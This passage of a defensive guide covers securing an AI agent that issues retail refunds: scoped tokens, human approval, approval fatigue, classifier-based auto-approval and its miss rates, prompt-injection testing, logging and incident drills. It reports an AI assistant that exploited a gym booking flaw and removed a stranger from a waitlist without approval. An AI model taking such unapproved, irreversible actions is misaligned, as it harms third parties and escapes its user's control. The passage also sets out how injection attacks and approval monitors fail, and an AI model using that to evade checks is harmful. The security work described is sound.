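No finished standard yet covers the whole sequence from agent identity to payment. Kasselman and colleagues have submitted a draft called "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization" to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the draft's third revision as an individual draft, meaning the IETF had not made it a standard. OpenAI also cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative among efforts to extend existing security frameworks to agents.

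The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on unfinished work too. The OAuth version it requires, 2.1, is still an IETF draft, and so is the method it now prefers for identifying a harness to an authorisation server. The July revision deprecated an older method and kept it only for compatibility. In spring 2026, MCP's labels for how sensitive or trustworthy a tool's data is were also drafts.

The retailer doesn't need to wait for these standards, because short-lived tokens and separate identities are established practice in other software. But the retailer should keep the details of its tokens inside the broker and the program in front of the payment system, so that it can adopt a standard later without rebuilding the agent.

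### What a narrow token changes

The benefit is easiest to see by comparing what a thief could do with each credential.

| Stolen credential | What the thief could do | How long it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent payment login | Issue refunds of up to $50, 40 times an hour | Until someone cancels it |
| Task token | Request a refund on that customer's orders, if the broker doesn't also check the agent's identity | Up to 15 minutes |
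| Refund token | Pay $32 to the customer who is owed it | Up to 5 minutes, once |

The permanent login could cost the retailer $2,000 an hour, even after the agent has stopped. With refund tokens, stopping the broker prevents new ones, and the old ones soon expire. If the broker issues 40 an hour at an even pace, the average number still valid at any moment is at most:

**40 tokens an hour × 5/60 of an hour ≈ 3.3 tokens**

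At $50 each, those tokens could pay out about $167. An attacker who triggered all 40 at once could raise that to $2,000, so the broker should also limit how many tokens it issues in any five-minute period. The money would still go only to cards that customers had used for their own orders.

A customer who lies about a broken kettle will receive a valid token, because the order is real and the amount is correct. Someone who takes over the broker can issue tokens for other orders, up to the payment system's limits. The token permits payment only to the original card, so it can't be used to refund a customer whose card has expired. An employee who confirms the new card should issue that refund under their own login, so the log shows that a person made the payment.

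## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The refund agent already passes requests for a new card to an employee. The retailer has to decide which other actions should wait for a person's approval.

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on an AI agent that took an irreversible action without anyone's approval. A man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that one user could cancel another's place and removed a stranger from the list.

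The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) points out that the man hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't undo it. It recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. If the assistant had needed permission to change another customer's booking, the man could have refused. But each request takes someone's time, and people who receive many tend to stop reading them.

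### Sorting actions by risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise companies to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it. The retailer might classify its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Impact | Can the retailer undo it? | Likelihood of a bad request | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 to the original card | Low | Only before the money leaves | High, since anyone can email | Automatic, within the payment system's limits |
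| Refund above $50 to the original card | Moderate | Only before the money leaves | High | An employee approves it |
| Refund to a new card | Moderate | Rarely | High, since thieves would ask for it | An employee contacts the customer and issues it |
| Delete log entries | High | No | Low | The agent has no tool for this |
| Raise its own refund limit | High | Not the refunds already paid | Low | Never allowed |

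Likelihood is the hardest of the three to judge, because an attacker who finds an email that tricks the agent will send it again. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to let an agent take a severe, irreversible action without approval. Likelihood estimates are more useful for choosing which minor actions to check occasionally.

The retailer can also change how an action ranks. For example, holding refunds for six hours makes them easier to reverse, so approving them automatically is less risky. OpenAI recommends defining an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for every such boundary.

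ASD's ACSC says system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs a person's approval. Otherwise, an attacker whose email persuades the agent to pay a bad refund could also persuade it that the refund is routine. The agent can still ask for help more often than the rules require. The retailer's payment system enforces the threshold by rejecting any refund above $50 that lacks an employee's approval.

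### What the approver needs to see

OpenAI says reviewers need the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Allow the agent to use the payment system?" gives an employee almost nothing to judge. A useful request would look more like this:

| Field | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Pay $68 |
| Resource | The customer's order for one coffee grinder, price $68, no earlier refund |
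| Destination | The card that paid for the order |
| Recovery | Staff can cancel until 6 p.m. |

The last row is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that these requests should show whether someone can recover from the action. Ordinary software should fill in all four rows from the retailer's records, not from the agent's description. The approval should cover only that order and amount, which the broker can ensure by issuing a token that permits only a $68 refund on that order.

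Coding agents make this harder because they usually ask for permission to run a command, and the user may not be able to tell from the command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examined, 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking.

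Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that finds out what a command does before anyone approves it. It works in four steps:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox with the network off.
2. It records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and which connections it attempted.
3. A separate AI model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
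4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Caper allowed the harm in 7.8% of them, compared with 35.3 to 94.1% for six existing systems. It blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. They were testing their own system and ran each task once, but the result makes sense because the harmful and harmless commands were identical and only their effects differed.

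A company could show the same report to a person. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email or a payment, so the retailer couldn't use it to try out a refund. The retailer doesn't need to, because the payment system can show a refund's effect in advance.

### Approvers stop paying attention

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users approved about 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026.

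An approval rate that high is by itself weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic notes that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan only because there is a better way to write the code.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

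Fatigue can explain only part of this, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have struggled to read the commands, or cared less because they weren't working on their own code. Developers protecting their own laptops might do better. Anthropic ran the study to compare people with a product it sells, which is another reason to repeat it independently.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers were looking less closely. But the study didn't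 count missed errors, so they may also have approved more because they had learned that the agents' code was good.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if reviewers run out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model in which reviewers tire with each request. The safest policy in the model sends them only some of the risky actions. The paper didn't test this on people, so the retailer can't use it to work out how many requests an employee can handle.

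### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce approval requests is to set limits within which the agent can act without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and needs permission only to go outside it.

Anthropic measured this among its own staff, who may use the tool differently from other companies' employees. The figure measures how often people were interrupted, not how much harm was prevented. But the sandbox restricts every command whether or not anyone is paying attention, so fewer approval requests don't necessarily mean less protection.

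Sandboxing matters even more when the approver isn't a programmer. Anthropic decided that users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so it runs the agent in a virtual machine with fixed limits. Likewise, the retailer's customer service staff can judge whether someone is owed $68 for a coffee grinder, but they shouldn't have to approve a Python script.

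### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the remaining approval requests with checks by a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. A fast filter screens riskier actions, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

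The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It excludes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward a bad decision, and the documents the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions.

Anthropic has published several error rates:

| What the classifier judged | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
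| Risky actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The second row is the most relevant to everyday work, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At 17%, an agent that attempted ten such actions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, if the classifier's errors were independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change may not want it to overwrite the change's history.

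Anthropic also reports that serious harm was less common with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of manually approved ones. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, and outside results are less favorable. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six systems, including auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

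The evidence suggests that auto mode is better than a person who clicks "approve" without reading, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than an expert who reads a few important requests carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for many customers but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Enterprise administrators can turn auto mode off.

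### Stored approvals and second agents

Many coding tools let users approve an action once or for a whole session. NVIDIA opposes storing any approval for an action that breaks the sandbox's normal rules. In its example, a user has a good reason to let the agent edit the terminal's settings file once. If the tool remembers the approval, an attacker can later use the agent to add malicious code without further approval.

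OpenAI accepts temporary permissions as long as they don't become permanent, and says the company should reassess the task after each approved exception. Temporary permissions save people from answering the same question repeatedly, but an attack can happen in the ten minutes after an approval as easily as a month later.

How much the time limit matters depends on what the grant covers. If an agent has permission to edit a settings file for five minutes, an attacker needs only one edit to do harm. Permission to pay $68 on one order, once, within the same five minutes gives an attacker very little. NVIDIA's stricter rule therefore makes sense for exceptions to a sandbox, while OpenAI's is reasonable for a business action that software can describe exactly.

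NVIDIA's rule also depends on exceptions being rare, and NVIDIA warns that people get used to approving requests. It expects administrators to allow routine operations in advance so that few requests reach the user. Without that preparation, users may find their own ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code.

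Sources also disagree about whether another AI system can approve actions in place of a person. ASD's ACSC suggests that a second agent check new tasks against the company's policy. It recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. OpenAI also sees a use for review models, but says these advisory checks must never be the only protection against effects that "must not occur automatically".

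Both positions require a stronger check than a model for the most harmful actions, so they differ mainly over the moderately harmful ones. Two agents that use the same model and read the same email may both follow the same injected instruction, so their agreement may be weak evidence that an action is safe. For refunds below $50, the retailer could use a second model to hold suspicious cases for staff. That model should not be able to raise the payment system's limits.

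### Reviewing the refunds

Suppose the agent proposes 300 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one properly. Reviewing them all would take:

**300 refunds × 2 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours a day**

If 10% of the refunds are above $50 and the retailer reviews only those, the work falls to:

**30 refunds × 2 minutes = 60 minutes, or 1 hour a day**

The other 270 refunds go out without review. The retailer accepts this because the payment system already limits how much they can cost. With a $30 threshold, staff would review more refunds, but if 40% of refunds exceeded it, the review would take four hours. Staff would also see four times as many requests and might read each one less carefully.

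An attacker could also flood the queue. If 200 requests above $50 arrived in one day, a proper review would take six hours and 40 minutes, and an employee with one hour would be tempted to approve them in bulk. The payment system should therefore never approve a refund just because nobody has reviewed it. It should hold the refund until someone does, and alert a manager if the number waiting rises suddenly.

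*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from it, so the retailer shouldn't give this job to someone whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks and planting known errors to see whether they notice. The retailer could add one invented refund a day, for an item the customer never returned, and make sure that no money goes out if it's approved. This would take about 40 minutes over 20 working days and show how many bad refunds the reviewers catch.

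## Testing the controls and responding when they fail

The refund agent now has limits on its files, network, tools, credentials and payments. One wrong setting could disable any of them, as Anthropic learned when its supposedly offline test machines turned out to have internet access. The retailer has to test each limit before the agent handles real refunds, and practise what to do if one fails.

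### Testing the boundary

OpenAI recommends planting harmful instructions in otherwise useful content and tracing them to the system they would affect, to confirm that something limits their effect. The retailer can run this test harmlessly by using invented customers. For example, a test email from one invented customer might complain about a broken kettle and also ask for a refund on another invented customer's order.

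A current model will probably ignore the extra request, which would leave the checker, the broker and the payment system untested. The tester should therefore replace the model with a short script, as in the tests of tool combinations. The script returns the second customer's order number, as the reader would if the email had misled it, and the checker should reject that number.

The tester should then skip the checker and request a refund token for that order directly from the broker. After that, the tester can skip the broker too and send the payment system a token with an altered amount. If every test began with an email, the checker would stop them all, and a fault in the payment system might go unnoticed until the checker failed as well.

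The same approach works for each kind of limit:

| Limit | What the script tries | What should happen | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Change a file outside `/work` | The operating system refuses | The file itself |
| Network | Send an invented address to the retailer's own test server outside the company | The connection fails | The test server's log |
| Tools | Look up the second customer's order | The lookup tool refuses | The order database's log |
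| Payments | Request $60 without approval, or use a refund token twice | The payment system refuses | The payment records |

The last column matters because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. A payment can go through even if the confirmation gets lost. An empty log on the test server is also ambiguous, because the server may have been down. The tester should briefly allow the connection, confirm that the address arrives, then block it and try again.

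### Testing the model

Boundary tests can't show how often a misleading email leads to a $40 refund the retailer doesn't owe, because the payment system permits that refund. To measure this, the retailer has to send many test emails to the real reader and count the wrong answers.

The test result is a rate, and changing a few words can alter it. ASD's ACSC warns that existing evaluations of agents may be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reproduce real conditions. Models may also behave differently during evaluation, so the test emails should look like real ones and arrive among them. Unlike model behavior, the operating system's write restrictions work the same way during tests and in normal use.

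Ordinary software usually gives the same answer to the same request, so one attempt per route is often enough for a boundary test. Limits that depend on timing are an exception. If two requests for the same refund arrive together, the payment system may check both before it records either, so the tester should send a batch of these requests at the same time.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer sends the reader 300 test emails and none of them succeeds. If each attack has a probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

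$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. For 300 emails without a successful attack, it gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would probably succeed at least once, so 300 clean trials are not very reassuring.

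Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no successful attack. At 1.5 seconds per model call, that is 75 minutes of computing, which is easily manageable for the retailer. Writing 3,000 different attacks is harder. If the tester wrote only ten emails and sent each one 30 times, and the wording alone decided whether an attack worked, the 300 runs would count as only ten trials, and the upper bound would be about 26%.

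Even 3,000 varied emails cover only the kinds of attack the tester thought of, so the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who designs something new for this agent.

### When to test again

OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again when it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a new execution environment. ASD's ACSC also recommends evaluating agents under changes of model. For the retailer, that could mean the following:

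| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reader moves to a new version | All the model tests |
| Tool | The refund tool gains a field for a note | Tool and payment limits, and combinations with other tools |
| Data source | Customers can attach photographs | The model, with instructions planted in photographs, and every path from a photograph to a payment |
| Autonomy | Refunds up to $100 no longer need approval | Payment limits, the estimated loss and the response drill |
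| Execution environment | The scripts move to another server | File and network limits |

The boundary tests are only scripts, so the retailer can run them all every night as well. That would catch a setting that somebody changed without telling anyone. If a test fails after the agent has gained autonomy, the retailer should take that autonomy away until it has fixed the fault. In the example above, staff would go back to approving every refund over $50.

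### What to record

Investigators need to connect a refund to the email that led to it. For the customer with the $32 kettle, the log might contain:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The customer, whose identity the mail system confirmed |
| Which agent did the work? | The refund agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
| What did it try to do, and where? | Refund $32 to the original card, through the payment system |
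| What did the controls decide? | The checker accepted the order, and the broker issued a token; no approval needed |
| What changed? | The payment system recorded a $32 refund |

Every entry also needs a time and a task number so that staff can match it with entries from other systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends keeping the model's raw output too, because a model may answer differently when given the same input again. Staff can also use the version number to detect an unannounced change of model, after which the retailer should repeat its model tests.

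An agent that can edit its own logs can erase the evidence of a mistake, and an attacker who controls the agent can use it to do the same. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it. The refund agent's harness can already add entries to its log store but can't change or delete them.

A compromised harness could still add false entries, so the broker, the network proxy and the payment system should keep their own records, under accounts that the harness can't use. If the harness records 30 refunds and the payment system records 34, staff can compare the two sets of records to find the four to investigate.

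Logs can create a privacy problem. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends capturing the full text of prompts and outputs, while OpenAI prefers references and records of decisions, with as little sensitive content as possible. Full text helps explain why an agent acted as it did. But a year of full logs would hold 730,000 customer emails, some of which may mention an illness or a divorce.

The refund agent can mostly avoid this conflict. Its emails are already in the mailbox, so the log needs only a reference to each one and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the text. The reader's raw output is an order number and a reason, which the log can keep in full. A general office agent that draws on dozens of sources is harder. Its owner might keep full text for 30 days in a store that few people can open, and keep the other records for longer. A slow attack could outlast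 those 30 days, so the company has to accept losing some evidence in return for privacy.

Anyone who uses an AI model to search the logs should isolate that model too. A malicious email in the evidence can mislead the investigator's model just as it misled the agent.

### Responding in order

Microsoft advises putting one person in command of an incident, who need not be the deepest technical expert. The retailer should name that person in advance, and write down how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it restarts. The response then has six steps:

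1. Stop the run, so that the harness reads no more emails and starts no more scripts.
2. Revoke its authority. The broker issues no new tokens and refuses the old ones.
3. Contain whatever caused the problem. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling a connector that exposes data, blocking the document or email behind an injection, and disabling tools that an agent has misused or making them read-only. If the malicious email stays in the inbox, the refund agent may read it again when it restarts.
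4. Check whether data left. The order database's log shows which records the agent read, and the network logs show where it sent anything. A disclosure may oblige the retailer to notify people by a legal deadline, so its lawyers need to know early.
5. Repair the damage and its cause. Staff cancel improper refunds, engineers restore the last good version, and a tester repeats the attack. One failed repeat is good evidence that a payment limit works again, but very weak evidence about a model.
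6. Learn from it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one to two weeks, aimed at improving the system and not at blaming people. The attack should become one of the regular tests.

Guidance differs on whether to contain an agent or collect evidence first. Microsoft puts containment before investigation, while the Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies before containment. Waiting for a copy is expensive when an agent can pay out $2,000 an hour. The retailer can instead suspend the agent's virtual machine, which stops the agent and preserves its memory for copying later. The retailer also has to pause the automatic deletion of old sandboxes so that evidence in them isn't lost.

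The severity of an incident depends on what the agent completed as well as what it attempted. A blocked attempt to send out customer data is much less serious than a successful one, but it still deserves investigation because the next attempt may use a route that nobody has blocked.

### Why stopping is not enough

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its tokens. Suppose the refund agent receives a 15-minute task token at 10:00, and an attacker copies the token to another machine. If staff stop the agent at 10:04, the attacker can keep using the copy for another 11 minutes.

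Whether staff can cancel a token before it expires depends on how other systems check it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference, and the receiving system checks with the issuer what it permits on every use, so the issuer can cancel it almost at once. In the other, the token contains everything the receiving system needs to decide, so that system may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, and a short lifetime limits the damage.

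Many programs also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token may leave the current access token working until it expires. A server following this standard also reports success even when it receives an invalid token, so a responder who pastes in the wrong text could get the same reply as one who has cancelled the right token. The safest check is to try the old token on a harmless request.

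The standard lets a program cancel only its own tokens, which is a problem when that program is under attack. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a way for a security tool to ask for all of a user's tokens to be cancelled.

Cloud credentials can last much longer than the retailer's. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. Amazon's systems check permissions on each use, so an administrator can disable a stolen credential by removing its permissions. The change may take a few minutes, though, and a separate policy on a database or file store may still let the thief in. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can also refuse every credential issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs then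 have to obtain new ones.

Revoking authority doesn't stop everything either. If the payment system has already accepted a refund and is holding it for six hours, the money will still go out unless someone cancels the refund.

### A drill for the refund agent

OpenAI recommends running response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The retailer can combine these two in a single drill. An engineer installs an altered refund component that approves orders too old to qualify. Seventeen invented customers then send emails 90 seconds apart, each about an old $50 order. The broker checks who owns each order and what it cost, but not its age, so it issues the tokens. The refunds would go to the retailer's own cards, and the staff on duty don't know what to expect.

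With illustrative times, the drill might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The component approves its first bad refund. Its script also tries to send an invented address to the test server. The connection fails and triggers an alert. |
| 10:06 | The engineer on call opens the alert. |
| 10:15 | She rules out a harmless fault and takes command. |
| 10:24 | She suspends the harness. The component has approved 17 refunds. |
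| 10:30 | A colleague playing the attacker uses a copied task token, issued at 10:24, to get an 18th refund on another old order. |
| 10:33 | She sets the broker to refuse every existing task token. The colleague's next attempt fails. |
| 10:35 | She disables the refund component, and staff take over the emails. The last refund token expires by 10:38. |
| 10:50 | Staff cancel all 18 refunds. The first was due for release at 16:00. |
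| 11:20 | The network and test server logs show no sign that data left. |
| 13:00 | Engineers restore the previous version, repeat the attack and run the boundary tests. |
| 14:00 | The head of customer service approves a restart. |

The 18 refunds came to $900, and the six-hour hold kept the retailer from losing any of it. The retailer had assumed it would need two hours to stop an attack and could lose up to $4,000 in that time. In 33 minutes, an attacker could take about $1,100 at the full rate of 40 refunds an hour, or $2,000 by using the whole hour's allowance at once.

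The refund at 10:30 showed that the broker accepted a token from a machine that wasn't the refund agent, and that stopping the agent didn't prevent this. The broker should check the agent's identity as well as the token, and the control that stops an agent should also make the broker refuse that agent's tokens.

The retailer could also save most of the first 24 minutes. Its scripts never need to contact the internet, so a blocked connection could pause refunds automatically. OpenAI would limit automated responses to actions like this one, which have narrow effects and which the company has approved in advance. An unnecessary pause would only delay some refunds.

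The blocked connection alerted the engineer, but a real attack might not include one. An altered component that only approved bad refunds, within the payment system's limits, could run for much longer before anyone noticed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises with different scenarios, so the next drill could leave out the connection and start at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If nobody notices until Monday, the retailer should base its estimate of the largest loss on that delay instead of the 33 minutes.

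## How the security frameworks compare

Before the refund agent goes live, an auditor or a large customer may ask the retailer which security framework it follows. The main frameworks come from government agencies, a community of security experts and two AI companies. None of them is a law, so a company has to follow one only if a regulator, a contract or its own policy requires it. They cover different parts of agent security, and some of the best known are still unfinished.

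### Guidance from the Five Eyes agencies

ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA from the US and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies, and labelled each group of recommendations to show whether it applies to developers, vendors or operators. ASD's ACSC describes it as general advice and accepts no liability for losses from relying on it.

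The guidance covers more ground than the two company guides. It sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected components, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. It makes more than 100 recommendations, from checking inputs to making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The agencies don't rank them, so a small company gets little help deciding what to do first. The appendix is a better starting point because it lists ordinary security work to finish before adopting an agent, such as replacing permanent credentials with temporary ones and testing the plan for responding to incidents.

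The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangers that arise when components interact, even if each one works as intended. Suppose the retailer's harness repeats any refund request that gets no reply, and its broker issues a new token for every request. Together, these rules could pay a customer twice unless the payment system checks its own records. Someone who reviewed one component at a time could easily miss this.

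### NIST's reports and plans

NIST has published a good deal about agents since January 2026, but no finished set of controls for them. Its newest documents are hard to find by searching for "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead, so a search needs both terms.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), also called AI 800-5, summarizes the public comments that NIST requested in January. Commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats, that worries about security hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Although the report is numbered like a standard, it sets no requirements, and its findings are the opinions of those who chose to reply.

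The most common request in replies to NIST's request for information was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI products, both asked for this. It would spare companies a second set of rules and also suit large vendors that already follow the existing ones. But the Five Eyes agencies, which have no product to sell, also want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks.

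NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (NIST, 2026). The initiative is a programme of work, so a company can't comply with it. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) lists the initiative's three aims: to help industry develop standards, to encourage open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research into agent security and identity. NIST says the research includes security evaluations that will help consumers compare products.

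### The planned controls for agents

A set of overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is the part of NIST's work most likely to become a practical checklist. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. An overlay can select or change controls, add advice and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might, for example, set how long an agent's credentials may last. A company that already uses the catalogue could then include agents in its existing security reviews.

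NIST proposed five SP 800-53 control overlays for AI in August 2025. Two would cover agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals. Its only detailed text was an outline for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. That outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), put the agent overlay last in the planned order and gave 2027 as the expected completion date for the series.

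The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. Until NIST publishes the agent overlays, a vendor cannot truthfully claim to follow them.

### NIST's newer documents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, such as AI laboratories, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort of their kind for agents, although the NSA and CISA had already co-written the Five Eyes guidance.

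The practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks its operator's policies or controls. The agencies treat an action caused by a hidden instruction in an email as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. An invoice agent that renewed a subscription on its own initiative could therefore cause a control incident, but EchoLeak would not count as one. A company that based its whole response plan on these practices would still need to plan for attacks.

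Eleven days later, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which the company can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

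NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. The retailer already follows much of this approach with its tokens, broker and separate logs, so it needn't wait for the guide.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. A tester can already use it to look for kinds of attack that the test cases miss.

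### OWASP's lists

OWASP is an open community of security experts, best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. OWASP (2025) published a similar list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it. The list is for people who build agents, defend them or decide whether to use them, and OWASP presents it as a starting point for reducing risk.

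A separate OWASP list covers all applications that use large language models. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026 and says it draws on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which broadly means giving an AI system more access or freedom than it needs. The other seven include supply chain risks, misinformation and runaway use of resources.

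A ranking of risks across all applications may not fit a particular agent. For the redesigned refund agent, customers who lie about broken kettles are probably a bigger risk than prompt injection, and they don't obviously belong on a list of weaknesses in AI systems. The retailer should use OWASP's lists to find risks it has forgotten, and then rank the risks itself.

In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents. Calling it a standard doesn't make it legally binding. It is new, so buyers should ask vendors who advertise it which version they follow and how they check that their products comply. OWASP has also published a crosswalk between industry frameworks, which may help companies that have to follow several.

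### Guides from OpenAI and NVIDIA

OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise* in August 2026 for chief information security officers and others responsible for introducing agents. The paper sets out five principles and ends with a seven-item checklist for deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use. OpenAI calls its goal "governed agent autonomy", in which a company gives agents more to do as it gains evidence that the limits on them work.

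NVIDIA's guidance comes from its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It has a narrower scope, covering how to sandbox agents that run code, mostly coding agents on developers' machines. The red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more, but companies aren't obliged to follow any of them. NVIDIA tells companies to adapt all nine to their own uses and tolerance for risk.

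Other AI companies have published useful design methods, such as Meta's Rule of Two and Microsoft's labels for untrusted data, that address parts of the problem. An enterprise can use them alongside any of the broader frameworks.

### The main differences

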